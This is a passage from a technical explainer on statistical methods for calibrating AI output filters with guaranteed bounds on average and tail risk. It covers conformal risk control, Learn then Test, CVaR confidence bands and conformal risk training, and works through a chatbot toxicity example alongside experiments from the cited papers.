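With n = 999 and δ = 0.1, the added margin is 0.034. That is more than three times a target of 0.01, so no λ qualifies even if every calibration loss is zero. Bates and colleagues present this version only as an illustration. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is much tighter for rare failures because it takes into account that a small average loss leaves little room for variation. For yes/no losses they recommend an exact binomial bound. The choice makes a large difference at n = 999, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1:

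| Rule | Guarantee | Highest total calibration loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Marginal | 9 |
| Exact binomial bound, yes/no losses only | High-confidence | 5 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | High-confidence | About 4 |
| Simple Hoeffding bound | High-confidence | None qualifies |

For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which adapts to the variance of the losses and did best in their experiments.

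Conformal risk control with a target of 0.006 would give the same limit of 5 as the binomial method. For yes/no losses, a company can therefore get the stronger guarantee by running the same procedure with a stricter target. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes this approach for conformal prediction. The approach requires i.i.d. cases, not just exchangeable ones, because the averages and quantiles of an exchangeable sample may not converge to their true values as the sample grows.

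*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) obtains a high-confidence guarantee through hypothesis testing. The company lists a finite number of candidate thresholds and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that the true average loss exceeds α. A small p-value means that losses as low as those observed would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. The company keeps the thresholds for which it rejects the hypothesis, using a procedure that limits the chance of even one false rejection to δ. It may deploy any of these thresholds, and may use the same data to choose the one under which the most prompts are answered.

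The number of failures allowed depends on how the company corrects for multiple tests. With 100 candidate thresholds, the Bonferroni correction tests each at δ/100 = 0.001, which for yes/no losses allows only 1 failure among the 999 prompts. Fixed-sequence testing starts at the safest threshold, tests each candidate at the full δ and stops at the first one whose null hypothesis it cannot reject. It allows 5 failures, as many as the binomial bound, but the company must fix the order of the tests before looking at the calibration data.

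Learn then Test also works when a system has several adjustable settings. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for its hallucination check, which has one threshold, and Learn then Test with fixed-sequence testing for its omission check, which has two settings.

A method's name does not always indicate which guarantee it gives. *IntroConformal* (2026) removes non-factual claims from the answers of models that interpret images. It calls its procedure "conformal risk control", but the procedure is based on Learn then Test and Hoeffding's inequality and gives a high-confidence guarantee. Its individual tests use α = δ = 0.1, but the guarantee that covers all thresholds at once bounds the risk at 0.170. Readers judging such a claim should check whether the formal statement includes a δ and whether the stated α applies to one threshold or to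 the whole search.

### Bounding a quantile with the same rule

Conformal risk control can also bound the value-at-risk. Suppose the company wants the 0.99-quantile of the loss to be at most 0.3. This means the probability that the loss exceeds 0.3 must be at most 0.01. The company can therefore define a new loss that is 1 when the original loss exceeds 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and keep the average of the new loss at or below 0.01.

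In general, for a quantile at level β and a limit α, the company takes the largest λ at which

(number of calibration cases with loss above α + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 1 − β.

With 999 prompts and β = 0.99, at most 9 prompts may have a loss above the limit. Because the original loss never falls as λ rises, neither does the new loss, so the same proof applies. The new loss has a maximum of 1 whatever the original loss's cap B was, so a higher B does not require more data.

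The result is again marginal, so with a particular filter more than 1% of losses may exceed 0.3. Bounding CVaR requires a different method, because a yes/no loss doesn't record how far the original loss exceeds the limit.

### When the loss can fall as the threshold rises

The chatbot filter has a monotone loss only because the company counts the worst draft that passes. Suppose the company instead counts the draft that the chatbot sends, which is always the most detailed one that passes. In the first example, the three drafts were rated 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in order of machine score. If each is more detailed than the one before, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3 as λ rises, so it is no longer monotone. Adding a penalty for declining to answer causes the same problem, because the penalty falls as more drafts pass.

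The proof then breaks at the step that compares λ̂ with λ′, since a smaller threshold no longer guarantees a smaller loss. The rule can also fail badly in practice, because it searches for a λ with low calibration loss and may find one whose loss was low only by chance. In an extreme example by Angelopoulos and colleagues, each case has a loss of 1 with probability p at every setting except a safe one, independently of its loss at the other settings.

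Let p be 0.5, the target 0.2 and n 19, so that a setting qualifies if at most 3 of the 19 cases fail. A given setting qualifies with probability 0.0022. With 100 settings, the search usually finds none that qualifies and falls back on the safe setting, and the expected loss is about 0.10. With 1,000 settings, it usually finds one, and the expected loss is about 0.45, more than twice the target. With 99 cases instead of 19, the expected loss would be below one in a million even with 1,000 settings.

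One remedy is to replace each loss at λ with the case's highest loss at λ or any smaller threshold. In the example with three drafts, this gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, the same as counting the worst draft that passes. The guarantee then holds in full, but a high loss at a low threshold carries over to every higher one, so the company may have to choose a much stricter filter than it needs.

Angelopoulos (2026) shows in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the proof needs monotonicity only to establish *stability*. A rule for choosing the threshold from n + 1 cases is stable if leaving one case out and choosing again raises the loss on that case by at most a small amount, averaged over which case is left out. If this average increase is at most s, and the threshold chosen from all n + 1 cases has an expected loss of at most α − s, then the deployed threshold has an expected loss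 of at most α. For monotone losses, conformal risk control has s = 0.

For other losses, Angelopoulos estimates s by resampling the calibration data and lowers the target by that amount. In a test where an image classifier could decline to answer, with a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. The correction raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above it. When the loss was the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp, the estimate was only 0.00007. There is no proof yet that the resampled estimate is reliable. A correction of 0.006 would also lower a target of 0.01 to 0.004.

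Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, avoid estimating stability by restricting the search to m settings. If the cases are i.i.d. and the fallback setting has an average loss of at most α, the expected loss exceeds α by no more than

D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

Lowering the target by D restores the full guarantee if the fallback setting also meets the lower target. D depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of settings, which enters only through its logarithm. With 100 settings and B = 1, D is 0.056 for 1,000 cases, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. Aldirawi and colleagues also proved that the excess can be of order √(ln m/n) for this selection rule, so a better proof could improve the constants but not the rate.

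They tested the correction on an object detector, with a loss that combined missed objects and a penalty for too many detections. They used 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a target of 0.33. The test loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits with the uncorrected rule, 2% when they made the losses monotone and 1% with their correction. The detector reported an average of 5.1 objects per image with the uncorrected rule, 12.6 with monotone losses and 8.7 with the correction. The uncorrected rule's mean loss was close to the target, and a marginal guarantee permits such a spread, so the 48% is not evidence that the rule failed. The corrected rule did well although it apparently did not meet the theorem's conditions, since the fallback setting had a measured loss of about 0.32, above the lowered target of about 0.29.

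For a target of 0.01, D is larger than the target even with 10,000 cases. Learn then Test is more practical at such low targets, and it does not require the loss to be monotone. With the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and a fixed sequence, it can certify a threshold from 999 cases if the total loss is no more than about 4 at that threshold and at every threshold tested before it. The company can avoid the problem by continuing to count the worst draft that passes, but this would block some prompts for which the chatbot would have sent a harmless reply.

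## Bounding the tail with a stated confidence

The high-confidence method of Bates and colleagues also works for CVaR. The company replaces the upper confidence bound on the average loss with one on the CVaR and chooses λ by the same rule. The proof still holds because CVaR, like the average loss, never falls as λ rises.

Computing the bound is the harder part, because CVaR depends on a small number of bad cases and the calibration data may contain none of the worst possible losses.

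### From a confidence band to a bound on CVaR

In quantile risk control, Snell and colleagues first bound the whole loss distribution. Let F(x) be the true share of cases with a loss of at most x, and let F̂(x) be the same share in the calibration data. The company subtracts a margin from F̂ to get a lower curve G. It chooses the margin so that, for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, G(x) is at or below F(x) for every x.

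Such a curve has fewer small losses and more large ones than F, so each of its quantiles is at least as high as the true one. CVaR averages the highest quantiles, so the CVaR of G is an upper bound on the true CVaR. G assigns the maximum loss B to the share of cases it places beyond the largest observed loss, because the data don't show how bad those losses can be.

The simplest margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality and is the same at every x:

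ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The simple Hoeffding bound on an average has the same margin, but here the margin holds for every x at once. Budde and colleagues use a two-sided version, which also bounds F from above and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). With 6,000 cases and 95% confidence, the two-sided margin is 0.0175 and the one-sided margin is 0.0158.

Lowering the curve by ε gives the top ε share of the distribution the loss B. The rest of the tail then consists of the worst 1 − β − ε share of the observed losses. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) states the resulting bound, which for ε below 1 − β is

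CVaR_β ≤ [ε × B + (1 − β − ε) × A]/(1 − β),

where A is the average of that worst 1 − β − ε share.

Suppose that at some λ, 60 of 6,000 calibration prompts have a loss of 0.8, another 840 have a loss of 0.2, and the rest have none. At β = 0.9 the tail contains 600 prompts, 60 with a loss of 0.8 and 540 with a loss of 0.2, so the measured CVaR is 0.26. A margin of 0.0175 corresponds to 105 prompts, so the bound averages 105 losses of 1, 60 of 0.8 and 435 of 0.2, which gives 0.40. With the one-sided margin, the bound is 0.39.

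Even if all 6,000 losses were 0, the two-sided bound would be 0.0175/0.1 = 0.175. At β = 0.99, the margin of 0.0175 exceeds the tail probability of 0.01, so the bound is 1 whatever the losses are.

### A band that narrows in the tail

A constant margin is wasteful because the sample gives much more precise estimates of cumulative probability at the ends of the distribution than in the middle. If the loss distribution is continuous, the true share of cases at or below the i-th smallest of n calibration losses follows a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. With 6,000 cases, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.0065 for the median loss but only 0.00017 for the largest.

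The Berk–Jones band sets its i-th lower bound at the s-quantile of the i-th of these Beta distributions. It uses the same s for every i, small enough that all n bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. This s lies between δ/n and δ, and the lower bound at the largest calibration loss is s^(1/n). With 6,000 cases and 95% confidence, the band therefore assigns the maximum loss to between 0.05% and 0.2% of the distribution, compared with 1.75% for the two-sided DKW band. In the example above, the Berk–Jones bound on CVaR is about 0.29.

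Snell and colleagues tighten the band further by dropping the bounds on the smaller losses, which do not affect the tail. The remaining bounds can then be closer to the data at the same overall confidence. But the truncated band gives little information about quantiles below β, so the company has to decide beforehand on the lowest quantile it wants to bound.

They compared the bands on an image-labelling task with 500 calibration cases, β = 0.9 and 95% confidence:

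| Band | Guaranteed CVaR | CVaR on test data |
|---|---|---|
| DKW type | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

Part of the slack came from searching over thresholds. The loss in this test could rise or fall as the threshold increased, so Snell and colleagues divided δ among 500 candidate thresholds. This widens the DKW margin to about 0.096, nearly the whole 10% tail. A company whose loss is monotone in the threshold can skip this correction.

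Another part of the slack comes from covering the whole distribution. In trials with a single fixed threshold and δ = 0.05, the Berk–Jones band missed the true distribution somewhere in about 2% of trials, but the bound on the average over a range of quantiles never failed, because a band can miss at one point while that average stays below its bound. Methods built for a single risk measure can avoid this slack. In the image-labelling test, where the actual mean loss was 0.048, the Berk–Jones band gave an upper bound of 0.088 and the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas method gave 0.055.

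In return, the company gets bounds on several risk measures from the same data and can see how much reducing the bound on tail risk raises the bound on mean loss. When Snell and colleagues chose the threshold of an emotion classifier to minimize the bound on the mean, they could guarantee a mean of at most 0.147 and a CVaR of at most 0.700. When they minimized the bound on CVaR instead, it fell to 0.570, but the bound on the mean rose to 0.241.

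### Conformal tail risk control

Chen and colleagues drop the band in their 2025 method and estimate the chosen risk measure directly. For CVaR, the procedure has four steps:

1. At each λ, the company computes every calibration prompt's loss, which is again the worst human score among the candidate replies that pass.
2. It sorts the n losses and averages the worst 1 − β share to estimate the CVaR.
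3. It adds a margin for sampling error.
4. Starting from the lowest λ, it raises λ and stops at the last value before the estimate plus margin exceeds α.

The estimate in step 2 is an *L-statistic*, a weighted sum of sorted observations. For large n, its error behaves like an average of n independent terms plus a remainder that shrinks faster, so the error is approximately normal. The upper bound is

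U(λ) = estimated CVaR + z × σ̂/√n,

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for 95% confidence). For CVaR, the variance has a simple form:

σ² = Var(max(L, VaR_β))/(1 − β)².

The company estimates it by raising every loss below the measured VaR to the VaR, taking the ordinary sample variance of the result and dividing by (1 − β)². Variation among those losses then has no effect on the margin. One line of the preprint's proof has β instead of VaR_β inside the maximum, but the rest of the derivation requires VaR_β, and using β would usually give the wrong margin.

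In the example with 6,000 prompts, the VaR at 0.9 is 0.2, so the adjusted losses are 0.8 for 60 prompts and 0.2 for the rest. Their standard deviation is about 0.06, which makes σ̂ about 0.6 and the margin 0.013. The bound on CVaR is 0.273, compared with about 0.29 for Berk–Jones and 0.40 for DKW.

The same approach works for other weighted averages of quantiles, but with a different variance. For VaR, the variance depends on the density of losses at the quantile, which is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore use the bootstrap, recomputing the VaR on 1,000 resampled datasets.

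After calibration, the chatbot samples replies one at a time and sends the first whose machine score is below λ̂, the chosen threshold. This takes two attempts on average if half the replies to a prompt pass, and ten if one in ten passes. Chen and colleagues use this average to measure how much sampling a strict filter requires.

The company should limit the chatbot to as many attempts as there were candidates per prompt during calibration, and have it decline to answer if none passes. During calibration, the company recorded a loss of 0 for any prompt with no passing candidate, as though the chatbot had declined. A chatbot that keeps sampling will eventually send a reply to such a prompt, and calibration did not measure the harm of that reply.

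### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection for measuring toxic output. They generated 40 replies to each prompt with the language model Llama 2 7B, removed those that read poorly or closely resembled others, and kept at most 32 per prompt. In each run they calibrated on a random 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. They used 95% confidence, β values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and CVaR targets from 0.15 to 0.35.

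The "human" scores for the replies came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, not from people. For the machine scores, Chen and colleagues retrained Detoxify on three deliberately skewed selections of online comments. The three resulting scorers had rank correlations with the "human" scores of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings.

All three ways of computing the bound kept the average CVaR on the test prompts below the target. The normal margin left the least slack and needed the fewest attempts per reply, followed by Berk–Jones and then DKW. The normal margin's advantage grew with β, as the arithmetic of the DKW band would suggest. The lowest bound DKW can give is 0.035 at β = 0.5, 0.07 at β = 0.75 and 0.175 at β = 0.9, so at β = 0.9 it cannot certify any threshold for the target of 0.15. Scorers that agreed better with the "human" scores needed fewer attempts to meet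 the same target.

The guarantee does not depend on how well the two scores agree, so it would also hold if people did the rating instead of a classifier. But the measured overhead may not carry over to a real chatbot, because a scorer retrained from Detoxify may share many of Detoxify's errors, and real ratings are noisier. Labelling would also be expensive, since rating up to 32 candidates for each of 6,000 calibration prompts could take 192,000 ratings.

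The experiment provides little evidence about the 95% confidence level. Chen and colleagues averaged over 15 random splits for the normal margin and DKW, and over only three for Berk–Jones, which takes much longer to compute. A method whose bound held for only 85% of calibration sets would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding in all 15 independent trials.

It also provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. The strictest combination, a CVaR of 0.15 at β = 0.9, still permits total failure in 1.5% of cases, which is 150 times a rate of 1 in 10,000. The tail at that β held 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts, and the prompts came from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, so severe losses were plentiful.

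### When the calibration data contain no severe losses

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the method offers "provable guarantees" and control "with high confidence". For the normal margin, the theorem proves this only in the limit as n grows, which is a serious gap when failures are rare. The theorem also assumes that the losses have a positive density over their whole range. A chatbot filter violates this assumption because many prompts have a loss of exactly 0, but the violation is often harmless for CVaR, since only the tail affects the estimate.

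Suppose that at some λ the filter lets through a total failure on 1 prompt in 10,000 and is harmless otherwise. Its true CVaR at β = 0.999 is 0.1. About 55% of calibration sets with 6,000 prompts contain no failures. For these sets, the estimated CVaR and the sample variance are both 0. The margin is also 0, because it measures only the variation in the losses the company has seen. The upper bound is then 0, so the nominal 95% bound is wrong for about 55% of calibration sets.

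When failures are more common, the approximation can work with much smaller samples, but it can also fall short of the requested confidence. Shi and colleagues tested it with 200 calibration cases, β = 0.8 and a CVaR target of 0.4 on three tasks: marking polyps, labelling images and recognizing emotions in text. They asked for 90% confidence, but the method met the target in about 84% of trials on each task. They conclude that it does not provide valid control when the calibration set is small.

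However, part of the shortfall comes from measurement error, because Shi and colleagues measured the CVaR of each filter on only 500 test cases. Under the normal approximation, a method with exactly 90% confidence in the true CVaR would pass such a test about 86% of the time, so the approximation itself accounts for only about two points of the shortfall.

In the same trials, the truncated Berk–Jones band met the target CVaR of 0.4 every time, but it was far more conservative than necessary. The CVaR on the test data was typically about 0.33 below the target. For polyps, the average marked region was about twice as large as with Shi and colleagues' method.

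That method, occupancy-based quantile risk control, works for finite samples and uses the rank argument of conformal prediction. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range from 0 to B into n + 1 bins. If the company will face m future cases, every way of allocating them among the bins is equally likely. For each allocation, the method sets every future loss to the top of its bin and computes the CVaR of the m cases. The upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these CVaR values. In practice, a computer draws a large random sample of the allocations instead of listing them all.

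The resulting bound applies to the next m cases. If m is very large, the shares of cases in the bins have the same distribution as the random weights that Snell and Griffiths put on the sorted losses. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends that Bayesian approach to tail-weighted risk measures, also with finite-sample guarantees. On the three tasks, the occupancy method met the target in 93 to 96% of trials, and the CVaR on the test data differed from the target by 0.08 to 0.14 on average.

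The table compares the bounds for 6,000 prompts at 95% confidence. The second column uses the example with 60 losses of 0.8 and 840 of 0.2, whose measured CVaR is 0.26. The other columns give the bound when every calibration loss is 0. The occupancy figures assume a very large number of future cases.

| Method | Example, β = 0.9 | No losses, β = 0.9 | No losses, β = 0.99 | No losses, β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
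| DKW, two-sided | 0.40 | 0.175 | 1 | 1 |
| Berk–Jones | About 0.29 | 0.005–0.02 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.5–1 |
| Occupancy-based | 0.275 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Normal margin | 0.273 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The normal margin is much simpler to compute than the occupancy method and gives almost the same answer when the tail contains many severe losses, but the company should not use it when the tail contains few or none. The occupancy figures in the last three columns match the exact binomial bound for 6,000 prompts without a failure, which is a failure rate of at most 0.05%. At β = 0.999, the company therefore cannot certify a CVaR below 0.5 from this many prompts, however good its filter is.

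Finite-sample margins also exist for the direct CVaR estimate, but they need a known maximum loss or further assumptions. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, extend earlier results for bounded losses to unbounded losses whose tails are light enough. The constants in their bounds depend on the density of losses near the VaR, which an operator does not know. The company does not face this problem because human ratings on a fixed scale are bounded, but an operator that measures loss in money might.

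Like the proof by Bates and colleagues, the proof of conformal tail risk control relies on confidence bounds, not on the rank argument that the word "conformal" suggests. It therefore needs i.i.d. cases, not just exchangeable ones. None of the guarantees in this section covers prompts whose distribution changes after calibration. Chen and colleagues address this gap in their 2026 online method.

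## Bounding the tail on average over calibration draws

All the bounds on CVaR described so far require the company to choose a confidence parameter δ. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that conformal risk control can bound a quantile without one, but they left open whether it could do the same for CVaR. Yeh and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can, by applying ordinary conformal risk control to a transformed loss.

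### Calibrating on a transformed loss

Before calibration, the company fixes a number t between 0 and α. It then replaces each loss L by

t + (L − t)₊/(1 − β).

The cap B becomes t + (B − t)/(1 − β). The company then follows the usual rule and deploys the largest λ at which the padded average of the transformed losses is at most α.

The transformed loss never falls as λ rises, so the ordinary guarantee applies and its expected value on the next prompt is at most α. Writing L for the next prompt's loss at the deployed threshold, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then gives

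CVaR_β(L) = min over s of { s + E[(L − s)₊]/(1 − β) }

≤ t + E[(L − t)₊]/(1 − β) ≤ α.

The first inequality holds because a minimum over all s cannot exceed the value at s = t. The second is the ordinary guarantee. The proof requires only that the cases be exchangeable, although Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the method as one for i.i.d. data. The limit t ≤ α is necessary because the transformed loss is t even when the filter blocks every draft.

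Suppose the company has 999 rated prompts, B is 1, β is 0.95 and the CVaR target is 0.2. With t = 0.1, the transformed loss is 0.1 plus 20 times the excess over 0.1. The padded average is then

0.1 + 20 × (total excess + 0.9)/1,000,

which is at most 0.2 when the total excess is at most 4.1. With t = 0, the transformation just multiplies every loss by 20, and the rule becomes "total loss at most 9". That is also the rule for bounding the mean at 0.01.

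Suppose that at some λ, four prompts have a loss of 1 and the other 995 have a loss of 0.05. The total excess over 0.1 is 3.6, so this λ qualifies with t = 0.1. But the total loss is 53.75, about six times the limit that applies with t = 0. A company that could bound only the mean would need a much lower λ, mainly to remove losses of 0.05, which do not put the CVaR target at risk and which the tail method does not count.

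The same proof works for any risk measure of the form min over t of t + E[φ(L − t)], where φ is convex and never decreases. These measures are called *optimized certainty equivalents*, and they include the mean, CVaR and entropic risk, which penalizes losses exponentially. The proof also extends to a weighted average of several CVaRs, with a separate fixed t for each level.

### Choosing t

In the example, the total excess over t can be at most 9 − 49t. The table shows how many complete failures (losses of 1) this allows among the 999 prompts.

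| t | Highest total excess | Failures allowed if other prompts lose 0.05 | Failures allowed if other prompts lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | λ never qualifies | 9 |
| 0.05 | 6.55 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 1.65 | 1 | 1 |

The best t is close to the VaR at the threshold the company ends up deploying, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is lowest there. In this example, that VaR is the size of the routine loss. A poor t makes the filter stricter than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. For instance, if losses are yes/no and machine scores vary continuously, t = 0.1 gives an average CVaR of about 0.1, half the target.

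Yeh and colleagues recommend trying several values of t on separate data, such as the training set, and keeping the one that gives the largest λ. The company must not choose t on the calibration data, because t would then depend on the calibration prompts but not on the next one. The transformed losses would no longer be exchangeable, and the bound could fail.

For example, suppose the filter has only one setting besides blocking everything. Half the time, the 999 calibration prompts and the next prompt all have a loss of 0.18 at that setting. The other half, nine of these 1,000 prompts, chosen at random, have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The setting qualifies with t = 0.18 when every loss is 0.18, and with t = 0 when there are nine failures, so a company that picks t after seeing the calibration losses will always deploy it. The next prompt then has a loss of 1 with probability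 0.45% and a loss of 0.18 with probability 50%, so the CVaR is about 0.25, which is above the target of 0.2. If the company fixed t in advance, at any value, it would deploy the setting in at most one of the two situations, and the bound would hold.

### What the guarantee averages over

The theorem bounds the CVaR of the next prompt's loss when both the calibration set and the prompt are random. If many companies each draw a calibration set, deploy a filter and pool their losses, the CVaR of the pool is at most α. The pool's CVaR is at least the average of the filters' own CVaRs, because the pool's worst cases can come disproportionately from the worst filters. That average is therefore also at most α, but a particular filter's CVaR can be much higher.

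Suppose that 90 of 100 equally likely calibration sets produce a filter that always loses 0.1. The other ten produce a filter that loses 1 in 5% of cases and 0.1 otherwise. At β = 0.95, the two filters have CVaRs of 0.1 and 1. The average CVaR over the 100 calibration sets is 0.19, and so is the CVaR of the pooled losses. A guarantee with a target of 0.2 on either quantity holds, yet one company in ten has a filter whose worst 5% of replies are all total failures.

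Less contrived cases also vary a lot. With yes/no losses and t = 0, the worked example reduces to bounding the mean at 0.01 with 999 prompts. About 46% of calibration sets then give a filter that exceeds this target.

Yeh and colleagues call their bound "certain (as opposed to high-probability)", which is true only in the sense that it has no δ. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) develops a version for the same family of risk measures that bounds the deployed system's risk with a chosen confidence. In the paper's image-segmentation tests, this version met the target as often as requested, while the marginal method did not reliably do so. The marginal method does not guarantee this, but a company with a single filter usually needs a method that does.

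### The battery experiment

Yeh and colleagues tested CVaR control on a simulated grid battery. Each day, a neural network forecasts electricity prices for 24 hours, and an optimizer plans when to charge and discharge. The threshold λ scales the plan from 0 (no trading) to 1 (the full plan). The loss is the money lost on the day's trades, so it is negative on profitable days.

The loss rises with λ on a losing day and falls with λ on a profitable one. Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't allow for a loss that falls with λ. CVaR control can handle both cases if t is at least the cap at the lowest λ, which is 0 here. A profitable day's loss starts at 0 and only falls, so it never exceeds t and its transformed loss stays constant at t.

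The tests used β values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and CVaR targets of 2, 5 and 10. With the tuned t, the average CVaR on test data was between 65% and 81% of the target. The gap between the average and the target was widest for β = 0.99 at every target, and it generally shrank with larger calibration sets because the imaginary case had less weight. The cap was 100λ because no loss at full scale had exceeded 100 in the training and validation data. A price spike that caused a larger loss would violate an assumption of the theorem.

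The tuned t was close to 0 at β = 0.9 and 0.95, and about 40% of the target at β = 0.99. Yeh and colleagues report that the results were not very sensitive to t, partly because changing t by up to 50% made little difference. But a percentage change barely moves t when t is near 0, so their tests that shifted t by fixed amounts are more informative. At β = 0.9 with a target of 5, raising t by 2 reduced the average daily benefit, which is profit minus some operating penalties, from 21.3 to 18.1. Raising t by 5, to about the target, reduced it to 0.4.

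### Training a model for the calibrated threshold

Calibration normally starts from a finished model. If the model's errors force a low λ, the system loses much of its usefulness. *Conformal risk training*, also from Yeh and colleagues, instead teaches the model to perform well at the λ that calibration will choose. It splits each small batch of training data in two, using one half as a practice calibration set to determine λ and the other to measure performance at that λ. The training algorithm then adjusts the model, taking into account how each adjustment would change λ.

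This requires the derivative of λ with respect to the model's parameters. In the task of marking polyps in gut images, λ always equals the model's score for one pixel, so its derivative is the derivative of that score. In the battery task, the losses are convex in λ, and the derivative follows from the conditions for an optimal λ. After training, the operator calibrates once more on fresh data, and the guarantee depends on that final step.

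On the battery task, conformal risk training improved the objective by 7.2% to 22.6% on average compared with calibrating the original forecaster. The objective combines profit with small penalties for fast charging and for keeping the battery far from half full. Training the forecaster on the same objective without the calibration step brought no improvement. All three approaches kept the average CVaR below the target.

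The method also works when the target is an average loss. On the polyp task, the operator bounds the average share of polyp pixels that the model misses and wants to mark as little healthy tissue as possible. The table gives the share of healthy pixels marked by mistake.

| Target for missed polyp pixels | Original model | Further ordinary training | Conformal risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.841 | 0.811 | 0.465 |
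| 0.05 | 0.524 | 0.580 | 0.385 |
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.293 | 0.152 |

The retrained models did worse on cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well predicted probabilities fit the labels. It rose from 2.8 to between 5.8 and 11.9, so the scores would be less useful to an operator who also uses them as probabilities.

### The Bayesian view and its spectral extension

The random weights that Snell and Griffiths put on the sorted calibration losses are the gaps between n random points on the line from 0 to 1. The points stand for the unknown positions of the observed losses in the true distribution. Esfeh and colleagues adapt this to spectral risk measures. If the sorted points are T₁ to T_n, with T₀ = 0 and T_{n+1} = 1, the i-th smallest loss gets the weight

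W_i = ∫ ψ(p) dp, with p running from T_{i−1} to T_i,

and the cap B gets the last weight. For CVaR, only the part of each gap above β counts, and it counts 1/(1 − β) times. The company accepts a λ if the weighted sum is at most α in at least a share 1 − δ of random draws.

For the earlier calibration set, with four losses of 1 and 995 of 0.05, the weighted sum has a mean of 0.145, but its 95% quantile is about 0.22, so this λ fails at 95% confidence with a target of 0.2. With only three losses of 1, the quantile would be about 0.197 and the λ would pass. The marginal method allows four losses of 1 with t = 0.1 and six with t = 0.05.

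*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the guarantee of Snell and Griffiths as one of credibility, conditional on the observed calibration set, and notes that it assumes deployment data that are i.i.d. with the calibration data. Credibility is a probability about the unknown loss distribution, given the losses the company has seen. The result is not completely independent of prior beliefs about that distribution, although Snell and Griffiths state that their bound holds for every prior, because the random gaps keep the distribution they had before anyone saw the losses. Someone who was certain beforehand that the filter fails half the time would still believe it after ten harmless replies, whatever the weighted sum suggested.

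In the supplement to their paper, Esfeh and colleagues state a theorem that, for a fixed calibration set, the chosen λ meets the target with probability at least 1 − γ. Here γ, which is 0.001 in the experiments, covers only the computer's random draws. This guarantee is too strong, because a filter whose true risk is above the target can still pass if the calibration set happens to contain no failures. In the experiments, they count violations against δ = 5%, which is the level a reader should use.

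Many of the experiments used yes/no losses, for which CVaR adds little. In one test, the image model CLIP classified pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and calibration turned its scores into sets of possible labels. Averaged over targets of 0.1 and 0.05, standard conformal prediction included the true label 92.8% of the time, with 4.8 labels per set. Controlling CVaR at level 0.9 included it 99.5% of the time, with 101 labels per set. But because a missed label is a yes/no loss, a CVaR of at most 0.1 at this level is the same as a miss rate of at most 0.01, so a stricter target for the mean would have had the same effect.

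With 1,000 calibration images, a target average loss of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the random-weight method for the mean produced sets averaging 17.6 labels, compared with 71.2 for the risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues. The larger sets had 98.8% coverage, about what the simple Hoeffding bound would produce. For yes/no losses, the exact binomial bound that Bates and colleagues recommend coincides with the random-weight method, so using it should have closed most of the gap in set size.

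### Uses in planning and decision making

Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, calibrate the safety buffer a vehicle keeps around an obstacle's predicted position. They write a spectral risk measure as a weighted average, E[L × ψ(F(L))], where F(L) is the share of cases with a loss of at most L, and apply a weighted form of conformal risk control. The weights depend on the true F, which is unknown, so Eom and Ersal estimate it from separate data and rely on simulations to show that the estimate is good enough.

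An estimated F is a weaker basis for the bound than a fixed t, because a bad estimate can make the bound wrong, while a bad choice of t can only loosen it. If the estimate places the start of the worst 5% too low, the weighted average includes milder cases and understates the CVaR.

In their main test, a simulated vehicle met an oncoming obstacle in 1,000 runs, with position forecasts that were off by half a metre in each direction. Both planners used CVaR at level 0.9. The baseline estimated the risk by sampling from the faulty forecasts.

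| | Baseline | Calibrated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average planning time per step | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

Eom and Ersal attribute the remaining 6% to the marginal guarantee, which averages over all obstacle paths and can fail on a particular one. The comparison mostly shows the value of calibration, since only the calibrated planner had data that revealed the forecasting error. They did not test a buffer calibrated for the average loss, so it is unclear how much the tail measure contributed.

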